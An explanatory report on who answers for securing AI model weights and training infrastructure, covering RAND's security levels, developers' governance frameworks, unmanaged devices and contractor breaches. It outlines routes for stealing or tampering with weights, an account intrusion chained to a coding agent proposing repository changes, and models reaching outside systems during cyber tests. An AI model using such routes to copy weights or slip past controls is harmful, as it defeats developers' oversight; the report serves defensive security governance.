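# Executive accountability for the security of AI model weights and training infrastructure

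## What is being protected, and what makes an executive accountable for it?

Executive accountability for AI security concerns who in an organisation that builds AI models decides how well to protect them, and who answers when the protection fails. The organisation needs to protect both its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and its training infrastructure, which is everything people use to produce those numbers: computing clusters, code repositories, storage, test environments, credentials and staff devices. Decisions about protecting either usually involve a trade-off between security and speed of work.

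### Why a copy carries most of the value

Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model does its job well. The result is a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on which much later work builds, explains that producing weights takes computing power, data and a stock of technical improvements together. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, and a recent news report, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. By RAND's count, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and the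 model's architecture, which is the layout of calculations that uses the weights. In 2024 that computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

A stolen model is also more dangerous than the one customers use. The developer can no longer monitor its use, and the new holder can remove the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. The developer cannot recall the copy either. RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

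Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the methods and know-how needed to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a separate asset with its own security levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights run to terabytes, and a company can choose to keep them on a few closely watched machines.

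### Theft and tampering

The systems that let staff work on a model also let an intruder copy its weights or tamper with its training.

| Part of the infrastructure | How it can expose the weights | How it can let someone alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Weights sit in memory while the model trains or runs | An intruder can change the running job |
| Storage | It holds checkpoints, the copies saved during training so that a run can restart | The run may resume from an altered checkpoint |
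| Code repositories | Code that handles weights can also send them elsewhere | A changed training program changes what the model learns |
| Test environments | They may hold extra copies under looser controls | False results can let a faulty model through |
| Credentials | They open the other systems to whoever holds them | The same, where they carry permission to write |
| Staff devices | They carry credentials and sometimes weights | An outsider can act as an employee |

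The last row is not hypothetical: Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights.

Theft doesn't change how the developer's own model works, which is one reason it can go unnoticed. Tampering may leave the developer with a model it shouldn't trust, even if the attacker gets no copy. The two also need different defences, since a cap on how much data can leave a system slows a thief but doesn't stop someone from editing the training data. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rivals catch up, because a country that already has comparable models gains less from stealing a rival's model and more from secretly sabotaging it.

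RAND's 2024 study covers theft and excludes tampering, so an executive can use the company's level on RAND's scale to judge its protection against theft only. Later work has started to fill this gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) grades protections against tampering by the same classes of attacker.

### RAND's attackers and levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories ranging from stolen passwords to armed seizure of a building. It then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and estimated how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed at each attack against an ordinary technology company. In the example RAND (2024) gave when announcing the study, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding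 and using an existing weakness in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 percent chance.

The five security levels mirror the five attackers.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
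| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, a risk register |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced isolation of networks |

Each security level is defined by which attackers would be kept out. The measures listed for a level are RAND's best estimate of the minimum needed to keep those attackers out, but a company that installed all of them badly might still not reach the level. RAND stated explicitly that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

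RAND's experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states, so the upper levels of the scale are less certain. The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the spring of 2026, argues that the hacking ability of the newest AI models may now rival that of some of the best-resourced human groups. If so, a criminal gang with access to such a model is more capable than RAND's experts assumed, and protection that earned SL3 two years ago may not earn it today.

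Two documents from 2026 bring parts of the scale closer to a specification. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August, sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that it rates as highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and designed them so that an organisation could phase them in over six to 12 months.

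The other document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), deals with the top of the scale. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading developers, and it builds on the same NIST catalogue. It is designed to defend against an attacker comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. It calls for a network with no outside connections, with the weights inside "enclaves" that each occupy a single building and have a physical limit on outgoing data. It covers tampering and disruption as well as theft. The draft concentrates on whatever takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could be in a position to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

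The wait could be shorter for facilities that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that such facilities can be built to SL5 now with proven technology, provided that connectivity is limited and the software is fixed. Training is harder to secure because researchers keep changing things.

### Where developers stand

Most public estimates of the security level developers have reached come from outsiders. In May 2025 Thiergart put most leading developers at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some far behind, but she stressed that this was her own guess. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* placed leading developers broadly at SL3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted at least one SL4 measure.

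On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

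These people used no common test, so their estimates can't show a trend, but none of them places a leading developer solidly at SL4. Anthropic's standard for its more capable models was never meant to reach that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy, which covers criminals, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques.

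The timetable should bother a board. In May 2024 RAND listed measures such as centralising the weights and cutting the number of people with access, said that none was in wide use, and judged all of them feasible within a year. Two and a half years on, the best-known developers apparently still fall a little short of a security level that RAND thinks takes six to 12 months to reach. Technical difficulty can't be the whole explanation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists cost and organisational capacity among the reasons why available security fixes go unused. Tighter isolation and narrower staff access could also slow the development of models, which is Rosen's explanation, and somebody has to decide how much slowing is acceptable.

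### What accountability requires

RAND's security levels describe what it would take to stop a given attacker, but someone inside the company has to decide which attacker to defend against. Several roles are then involved, and companies get into trouble when they confuse them.

A responsible team does the work, such as installing patches, reading logs and closing accounts. The accountable executive is the one named person who must answer for the outcome and has the authority to change it. Many teams can share the work, but if several people are accountable for the same result, each can blame the others.

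A risk owner is the person entitled to decide whether to reduce a particular risk or live with it. This may be the accountable executive or someone more junior to whom the executive has delegated the smaller risks, but the executive remains accountable for delegated decisions. A risk owner who chooses to live with a risk should do so through risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision to leave the risk in place, with a reason, a name and an end date. A known flaw that nobody has signed for is therefore not an accepted risk, however long it has been there. The risk register in RAND's SL3 list is a natural place to keep these records.

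Accountability works when people act differently now because they expect to answer for their decisions later. An executive therefore needs the authority to make a decision, the information to know it is needed, and a reason to expect consequences for making it badly.

A chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs the security programme, lacks authority if they can recommend a fix but can't order one. Such a CISO will sensibly put effort into written warnings, since a warning on file is their only defence. After a breach, the company can dismiss them and hire another CISO with the same lack of power. For training systems, the authority that matters is often stop authority, the power to halt a training run, an evaluation or a release without anyone else's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example of such a halt in November 2026, when he announced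 a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next big training run, largely to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports. A security chief who has to ask for a pause like that has influence but not stop authority.

Gaps in an executive's information are harder to notice. An executive who believes that every copy of the weights is in a guarded data centre, when some are on laptops, will make decisions that would be reasonable if that belief were true. The problem is worse if executives are punished for risks they knew about and treated leniently for risks they didn't, because their safest course is then not to ask.

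The third condition is that the executive faces consequences, which can range from hard questions from the board to loss of pay or dismissal. Without them, even an executive with full knowledge and full power will tend to favour whatever does carry consequences. A late model carries them within days, while a theft may carry none for years. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. By the time a breach is discovered, the executive may have left. Consequences that depend on discovery are therefore weak, so a company that wants to meet this condition has to attach some to the decision itself, judged on what the executive knew at the time.

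### A flaw in a storage server

Suppose a storage server holding the checkpoints of an ongoing training run has a known security flaw. A patch exists, but installing it means halting the run for 48 hours. Until the server is patched, an intruder could use the flaw to steal a partly trained model by copying a checkpoint, or to tamper with the model by altering a checkpoint that the run later resumes from.

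The storage engineers are the responsible team and know how to install the patch, but they can't stop the training run. The CISO knows about the flaw and would take the blame for a theft, but can't stop the run either. The head of research has the power to stop it, but sees the flaw as one line in a long list of security tickets, and the company judges research on when the model is ready. The chief executive could overrule everyone and would have to answer to the board afterwards, but nobody has told the chief executive about the flaw.

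Each of them has only part of what accountability requires. Meanwhile the training run continues and the server stays unpatched, though nobody has decided that it should. The delay would count as risk acceptance only if someone with the authority to make that choice wrote down why the run comes first and the date the patch will be installed, and signed it.

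## Who makes the security decisions at frontier AI developers now?

A developer can decide in advance who must sign off on leaving a flaw like the one in that storage server unfixed, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the leading developers have done so. Most of the public evidence is in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks are fairly clear about who approves the release of a dangerous model but much vaguer about who decides how well to protect the weights. That is a problem because weights can be stolen before a model is released.

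### OpenAI

OpenAI works under two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. When it published the governance framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

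Dane Stuckey has been OpenAI's CISO since October 2024. The company's legal framework describes a security programme that encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access to them, logs that access and screens staff. The framework mentions the CISO only once, in a list of people who may propose changes to it. The list also includes the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, and the legal department runs the process for making changes. OpenAI does not say in the framework whom the CISO reports to or who is accountable for risks to the weights.

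The chapter on responsibility for managing risk assigns that responsibility to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the European Union. This shows which company a regulator should contact, but not who must approve an engineer's request to postpone a patch.

Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, also has a large say in security. He recently took charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters story that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. One unnamed source told Reuters that in August Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. This came after years of staff warnings about lax controls. A CISO usually can't reassign another department's engineers,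 so the arrangement may well get more done, but it also gives the power to speed up security work to someone whose main job is products. Reuters did not report how Sottiaux and Stuckey divide the decisions, or which of them would answer for a theft.

OpenAI has a more clearly defined process for decisions about dangerous capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. According to provisions that the research group SaferAI quotes in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, leadership can also decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI has also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, which Coulton (2025) describes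 as another advisory group.

The legal framework includes something close to risk acceptance. Before deploying a model, OpenAI writes down why the remaining risks are acceptable and what might later make that reasoning fail, which is roughly equivalent to an end date. The framework doesn't require a named signatory. But the procedure covers only four kinds of risk, all concerning what a model might do or help someone do: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Theft of the weights falls under a separate chapter on security, which lists controls but has no procedure for accepting the risks that remain.

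When OpenAI (2024) announced its board committee, the first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been overseeing his own management. After a 90-day review, the board adopted the committee's recommendations in five areas. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* lists independent governance first among them. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the organisation. The board of OpenAI Ireland also has an oversight role for European purposes.

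The committee has broad powers on paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a remit that covers the "safety and security processes and practices" of the company and its affiliates. The group says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model's release. That power gives the committee real leverage over misuse by customers but does less to protect the weights, because someone can copy a checkpoint months before there is a release to approve.

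Some of the published titles may already be out of date. The May framework lists a head of preparedness among those who can propose changes, but OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August, according to a blog post that relays a Financial Times report (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*).

### Anthropic

Anthropic comes closer to putting one person in charge, although that person isn't the head of security. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer. This officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. The policy's governance section gives no role to a CISO or any other head of security.

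If the unpatched storage server belonged to Anthropic, the officer could argue that fixing it was part of providing resources for the policy, and could perhaps refuse to approve the next stage of development. The listed duties don't include responding to a security flaw by halting a run already under way. The list isn't exhaustive, so the officer may have that power in practice, but a storage engineer couldn't tell from the policy.

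The board is more directly involved in security than this suggests, because it approves changes to the policy, and the policy has at times determined which attackers the company tries to stop. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic changed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders, including those working under pressure from a state. Anthropic explained in the policy's list of changes that the weapons scenarios it worried about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It also said that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

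That reasoning is debatable, but it is public, and it is the closest either company's framework comes to recording that someone accepted a risk to the weights. However, the entry has no signatory or end date. Anthropic admitted fifteen months later that it was not secure enough against such insiders, and an end date would have forced someone to revisit the decision before then.

Anthropic has loosened its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For models able to automate AI research, it now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety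 measures that it has yet to match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace. Whether or not that is right, dropping a fixed rule weakens a security chief's position inside the company. A security chief without the authority to stop work can cite a fixed rule when researchers want to continue. Without one, somebody has to win the argument each time. The most visible halt so far, November's training delay, came from the chief executive.

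Developers also choose their own level of protection. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models can automate AI research have security roughly in line with SL4, but says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. It has made its own security goals public and promises to grade itself against them.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company. The co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes for the remaining seats.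 Dario Amodei sits on the board and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it.

This structure protects directors from investors who want faster growth. Its effect on the security of a storage server depends on what the directors are told. Under the policy, they get quarterly updates on reports of non-compliance and prompt notice of any confirmed case that poses a material safety risk. Staff can take a complaint to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. A flaw that breaks no rule in the policy could go unnoticed in all of these channels.

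Anthropic's biggest recent change in security, like OpenAI's, came from reassigning staff. On 31 August 2026 the company said it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks, after its models reached other organisations' systems during such tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the security work includes reducing the number of people and automated accounts that can access the weights. At both companies, security work on this scale needed someone with the power to take engineers off products, and neither company's framework gives its CISO that power.

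### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 developers at the end of 2025. Its researchers drew up 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each framework on each criterion from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard). The governance criteria include whether a company has risk owners, an executive risk officer, committees that advise and challenge management, audits, and board oversight. One researcher scored governance and two others checked the results for consistency.

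| Developer | Governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| G42 | 38% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 23% |
| Amazon | 21% |
| Naver | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Magic | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% |

The median score was 20 percent. A company that copied the best provision on each point from its peers would have scored 75 percent, so most of the missing provisions already exist somewhere in the industry. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, came second, but that result warrants some caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

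In SaferAI's ratings of decision-making at 12 companies, the companies did best on procedures for deciding whether a model may go ahead, with ten scoring 50 percent or more. Few had people dedicated to watching the risk, and the median score was zero for both an executive risk officer and a management risk committee. SaferAI also found it unclear who makes the final decision on significant steps such as pausing development.

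Microsoft scored highest of the 12 developers on risk ownership, at 75 percent, because its framework delegates risk management to designated senior executives. This is the kind of provision the storage engineers would need, as long as one of those executives owns security risks as well as risks from a model's capabilities. Microsoft also has a chief responsible AI officer, although SaferAI found the officer's duties unclear. The company also scored highest on internal audit, at 50 percent, but got 10 percent or less for board oversight.

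Google DeepMind scores low even though its framework is more specific than most about security itself. The framework matches RAND's security levels to the capabilities of the company's models and gives reasons for each match. But it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes without explaining whether those bodies advise or oversee. It also does not specify who would be accountable if the protection fell short.

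Meta's framework mentions a leadership team for these decisions and sets out a clear procedure for making them. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the framework describes. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, the commitment might not apply. Meta also scored 10 percent or less on board oversight.

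xAI reserves more discretion. It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges a risk to be "material and unjustifiable". It scored 10 percent for its decision procedures and zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board. An executive can't be accountable for a risk that nobody has a duty to report, so the missing reporting line looks more serious than the loose wording.

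Amazon does better at keeping its security chief informed. Under its framework, any test result above a critical threshold goes to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. But the provision SaferAI quotes gives the security chief no say over what happens next.

SaferAI's comparison leaves out Chinese developers because they had not published frameworks for it to score. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not.

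### A promise about the weights

Governance scores cover every kind of catastrophic risk, but an earlier study dealt with model weights directly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect unreleased model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three quarters of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

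The commitment on weights had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Companies averaged 17 percent on it, the lowest of the eight commitments, against 53 percent across all commitments. (The results section gives 22.9 percent for weights, but only the abstract's 17 percent fits the individual company scores.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and NVIDIA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three indicators each. Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

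Some of those zeros mean little because several of the companies largely don't develop their own models, and anyone could download Meta's main models at the time. The companies had also never promised to publish evidence on this point. Still, each of the three indicators was publicly met by at least one company, so secrecy can't fully excuse the others.

### Reading the scores

Both studies measure what companies are willing to put in writing. Written commitments matter because staff, directors and regulators can hold an executive to them, and outsiders can notice when a company quietly weakens them.

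The scores are a poor guide to how safe the weights are. SaferAI points out that a company with strong security and thin documents can score below one with weak security and detailed documents. Companies also break written promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. Even measures that companies carry out as promised may not work, since neither study tested their effectiveness.

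Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first overall, with 83 percent, based on documents from a period when, according to Reuters, its own staff were complaining about security. SaferAI gave it 90 percent for both its advisory group and its board committee. No one would have expected from these scores that a product executive would take over the work on internal systems. Outsiders learned of that change from a news story citing unnamed sources.

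The results also depend heavily on what each study measured. Google came third of 16 in the White House study, while Google DeepMind came third from the bottom of SaferAI's governance table. Both findings can be true, because a company can publish plenty about its safety work and very little about who is in charge of it. The scores go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the February 2026 rewrite, and finished its assessment before OpenAI published its legal framework.

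A company might say that it withholds this information for security reasons, and Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about defences could weaken them. That is a good reason to keep the design of a storage system secret, but a weak reason to withhold which executive signs off on its flaws. Knowing the executive's job title would be of little use to an attacker. The person who holds it might become a target for blackmail or phishing, but OpenAI's CISO is already a public figure.

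### The companies compared

The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI rely on SaferAI's reading of their frameworks at the end of 2025. SaferAI's governance criteria cover risk officers, not heads of security, and someone it counts as a risk owner may be responsible for the risk from a model's capabilities but not for the risk of theft.

| Developer | Who runs security, and who is their superior? | Who can accept a risk to the weights? | Who can stop a run? | Which board body oversees this? |
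|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey, CISO; no reporting line in the 2026 framework. Thibault Sottiaux reportedly leads the work on internal systems | No named owner in the 2026 framework; leadership decides on risks from a model's capabilities | Leadership decides on safeguards and the board can reverse it; no procedure in the 2026 framework for halting a run over a security flaw | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation; board of OpenAI Ireland for the EU |
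| Anthropic | No role for a head of security in the policy's governance section | No named owner in the governance section; the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive announced the latest delay; the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions | Safety and risk committee; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Outside SaferAI's criteria | No clear risk owner | No firm commitment to halt | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
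| Microsoft | Outside SaferAI's criteria | Designated senior executives own risks in general | Clear procedure for approving models, but no firm commitment to halt | Little or nothing on a board risk committee |
| Meta | Outside SaferAI's criteria | No clear risk owner | A leadership team has a role; the promise to stop covers only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Little or nothing on a board risk committee |
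| xAI | Outside SaferAI's criteria | Some sign of risk owners, with few details | The company "may" shut a system down | Little or nothing on a board risk committee |
| DeepSeek | No framework by SaferAI's count | No framework | No framework | No framework |

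## How do unmanaged devices and accounts reach sensitive AI work?

The people who decide on security at an AI developer can protect only the computers and accounts that the company knows about. An executive who can halt a training run still cannot protect a checkpoint on a laptop the company has no record of. Companies try to prevent this by having people work on managed devices, which are computers and phones that the organisation has registered, can configure and can cut off.

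### How device management works

When a company buys a laptop, its IT department installs management software and a digital certificate, a file the laptop can later use to prove its identity. The department also records who will use the laptop in the asset inventory, a list of the systems the organisation runs and the owner of each.

The management software then typically encrypts the laptop's disk, sets a screen lock and installs security updates. It also keeps reporting the laptop's status, so the IT department can see, for example, when a researcher has put off an update for three weeks.

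The third step is a check at sign-in. When a researcher tries to open the code repository, the sign-in system verifies the password, looks for the certificate and checks the management records to confirm that the laptop still has the required settings. If the certificate or any of those settings is missing, the system refuses access even if the password is correct. Without this check, registration is close to voluntary, because the researcher can open the same repository from a home computer. The check also has to cover every way in, because engineers often connect to computing clusters with a key stored in a file, and those connections may bypass the normal sign-in page.

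Finally, the company removes devices that people lose, replace or keep when they leave. It cancels each device's certificate, erases the company's data and ends any open sessions. These sessions are easy to forget, and a browser that passed the check once may stay signed in for weeks.

An IT department can run all four steps, but it usually lacks the authority to make a senior researcher stop working when their laptop fails the check.

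### A gap of 600 devices

Suppose a developer's CISO accurately tells the board that every managed device is encrypted. The company's management software lists 4,000 devices, but the sign-in logs for the same month show 4,600. The other 600, or 13 percent of the devices in use, appear to be unmanaged, and the company doesn't know whether they are encrypted.

The real gap could be bigger, because some of the 4,000 managed devices may not have signed in that month. If 300 of them didn't, only 3,700 of the devices in the logs were managed, and the other 900, or nearly 20 percent, were unmanaged. The gap could also be smaller, since the logs may count a laptop twice after someone reinstalls its operating system. The company therefore has to match the two lists device by device. Even then, it would miss a laptop that holds an old checkpoint and never signs in.

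Suppose the matching confirms the figure of 600. Contractors own 300 of the devices, 180 came with a company the developer bought, 80 are test machines and 40 are researchers' own laptops. Those 40 laptops are less than 1 percent of the devices in use, but they may carry more risk than the other 560 combined if their owners can reach the weights. A board shown only a single percentage would not see this difference in risk.

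A gap like this can last for years if different teams keep the lists. The IT department is responsible for the 4,000 devices it manages, another team runs the sign-in system, and nobody is assigned to compare their figures.

### Personal laptops

In 2022, an intruder breached LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, through an engineer's home computer. According to RAND, the intruder got in through a flaw in media software that its maker had patched more than two years earlier. The intruder then captured the engineer's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

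Patching every computer LastPass owned would not have fixed the engineer's own computer. The engineer's choice of media software was a private matter, but the company had to decide whether someone with that much access could work from an unmanaged computer. A device check at sign-in would probably have made the stolen password much less useful. Someone would have had to impose that check on the engineers with the most access, who are often the people a company calls at night when something breaks.

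There is some evidence of similar habits at AI developers. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation coordinated with the State Department. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had learned of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, also described staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks.

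Gladstone protected its sources by not linking any problem to a particular company, which makes its findings hard to check. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views, and Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. An experiment on a laptop may also involve a small model whose weights are already public. The interviews are decent evidence that security habits were lax in 2024, but they don't establish that anyone had valuable weights on a laptop.

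Gladstone heard second-hand that a security official at one developer had told an AI worker that Chinese theft was not a concern, because no model resembling the developer's had appeared in China. But a thief could have kept a stolen model secret. An official who is unconcerned about theft also has little reason to look for unmanaged laptops.

Thiergart's remark about weights on researchers' laptops is more direct evidence, though she expected developers to move the weights entirely into data centres. At many organisations, neither IT nor the head of research decides whether people with access to the weights may use personal computers. IT writes rules for the computers it issues, and the head of research sets the deadlines, so a researcher whose company laptop is too slow can switch to a faster personal one without asking either. University laboratories that resist central security are even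 less likely to have a single rule.

### Contractors, acquisitions and test machines

A contractor's computer usually belongs to the contractor or their employer, so the AI developer can't configure it. The hiring manager judges the quality of the contractor's work and the purchasing department judges the price, but someone also needs to decide whether the contractor's machines are secure enough for the access the job requires.

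That decision is hard to make well because contractors have their own suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces outsiders' use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers. Mercor's breach followed one at LiteLLM, which allegedly resulted from fake security credentials from another company, Delve. Using a model is much less serious than having a copy of its weights. Still, a manager at Anthropic who approved Mercor could easily have been unaware of Delve.

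An acquisition can bring in hundreds of devices at once. The new staff need access on the day the deal closes, but replacing their laptops and merging two sign-in systems can take months. A US government review of a breach at Microsoft, for instance, mentions a laptop from an acquired company. Somebody has to set a date after which the old laptops lose access, but the executives who negotiated the deal have usually moved to other work by then, and the IT department doesn't want to lock out new colleagues.

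Test machines go unmanaged because people set them up in a hurry and expect to delete them soon. RAND describes a breach at the Sands casino company in which intruders entered through a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there and used them to reach the rest of the network. At OpenAI, staff often modified the environments where they test new models, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems, according to three people cited by The Indian Express. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

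Shared test machines are harder still. When Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026, the tests were running in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models' instructions said they had no internet access. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, a configuration error had left the machines connected, and neither company knew until extra monitoring revealed it. Anthropic says the machines were separate from its internal systems, so the danger was to outsiders and not to its weights. But the missing decision was who confirms that a machine is isolated before a test begins, and test machines inside the company need the same decision. When two companies are involved, each can assume the other has checked.

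Many unmanaged devices have permission to access sensitive AI work through exceptions, which allow a stated system or person to depart from a security rule. Most exceptions are sensible at first. For example, a researcher with a deadline in two weeks might need specialist equipment that works only with an old, unmanaged laptop, so the security team grants the laptop access. The laptop keeps that access after the deadline because nobody is responsible for ending the exception and nobody gains anything by doing so.

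### Accounts and outside software

Even a company that manages every laptop can lose control of its employees' accounts. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers at the security startup Hacktron, who publish as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July 2026. They started with OpenAI's public help forum. Discourse, another company, hosts the forum, and people could sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in OpenAI's own sign-in system let the researchers get from the forum into the employees' accounts.

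One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's internal code. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change to the main repository, then stopped. They got this far less than 72 hours after their first discovery, and the intrusion didn't depend on the state of anyone's laptop.

It is uncertain how much an intruder could have done from there, because the researchers didn't read the source code or test how much further they could go. They believed that other employees' connected services could have included Slack and email. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository contains neither the weights nor all of the company's code, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. An intruder who can propose a change also may not be able to get it accepted, since a company can require other people to review it first.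 Such a review protects against tampering but doesn't stop the intruder from reading the code.

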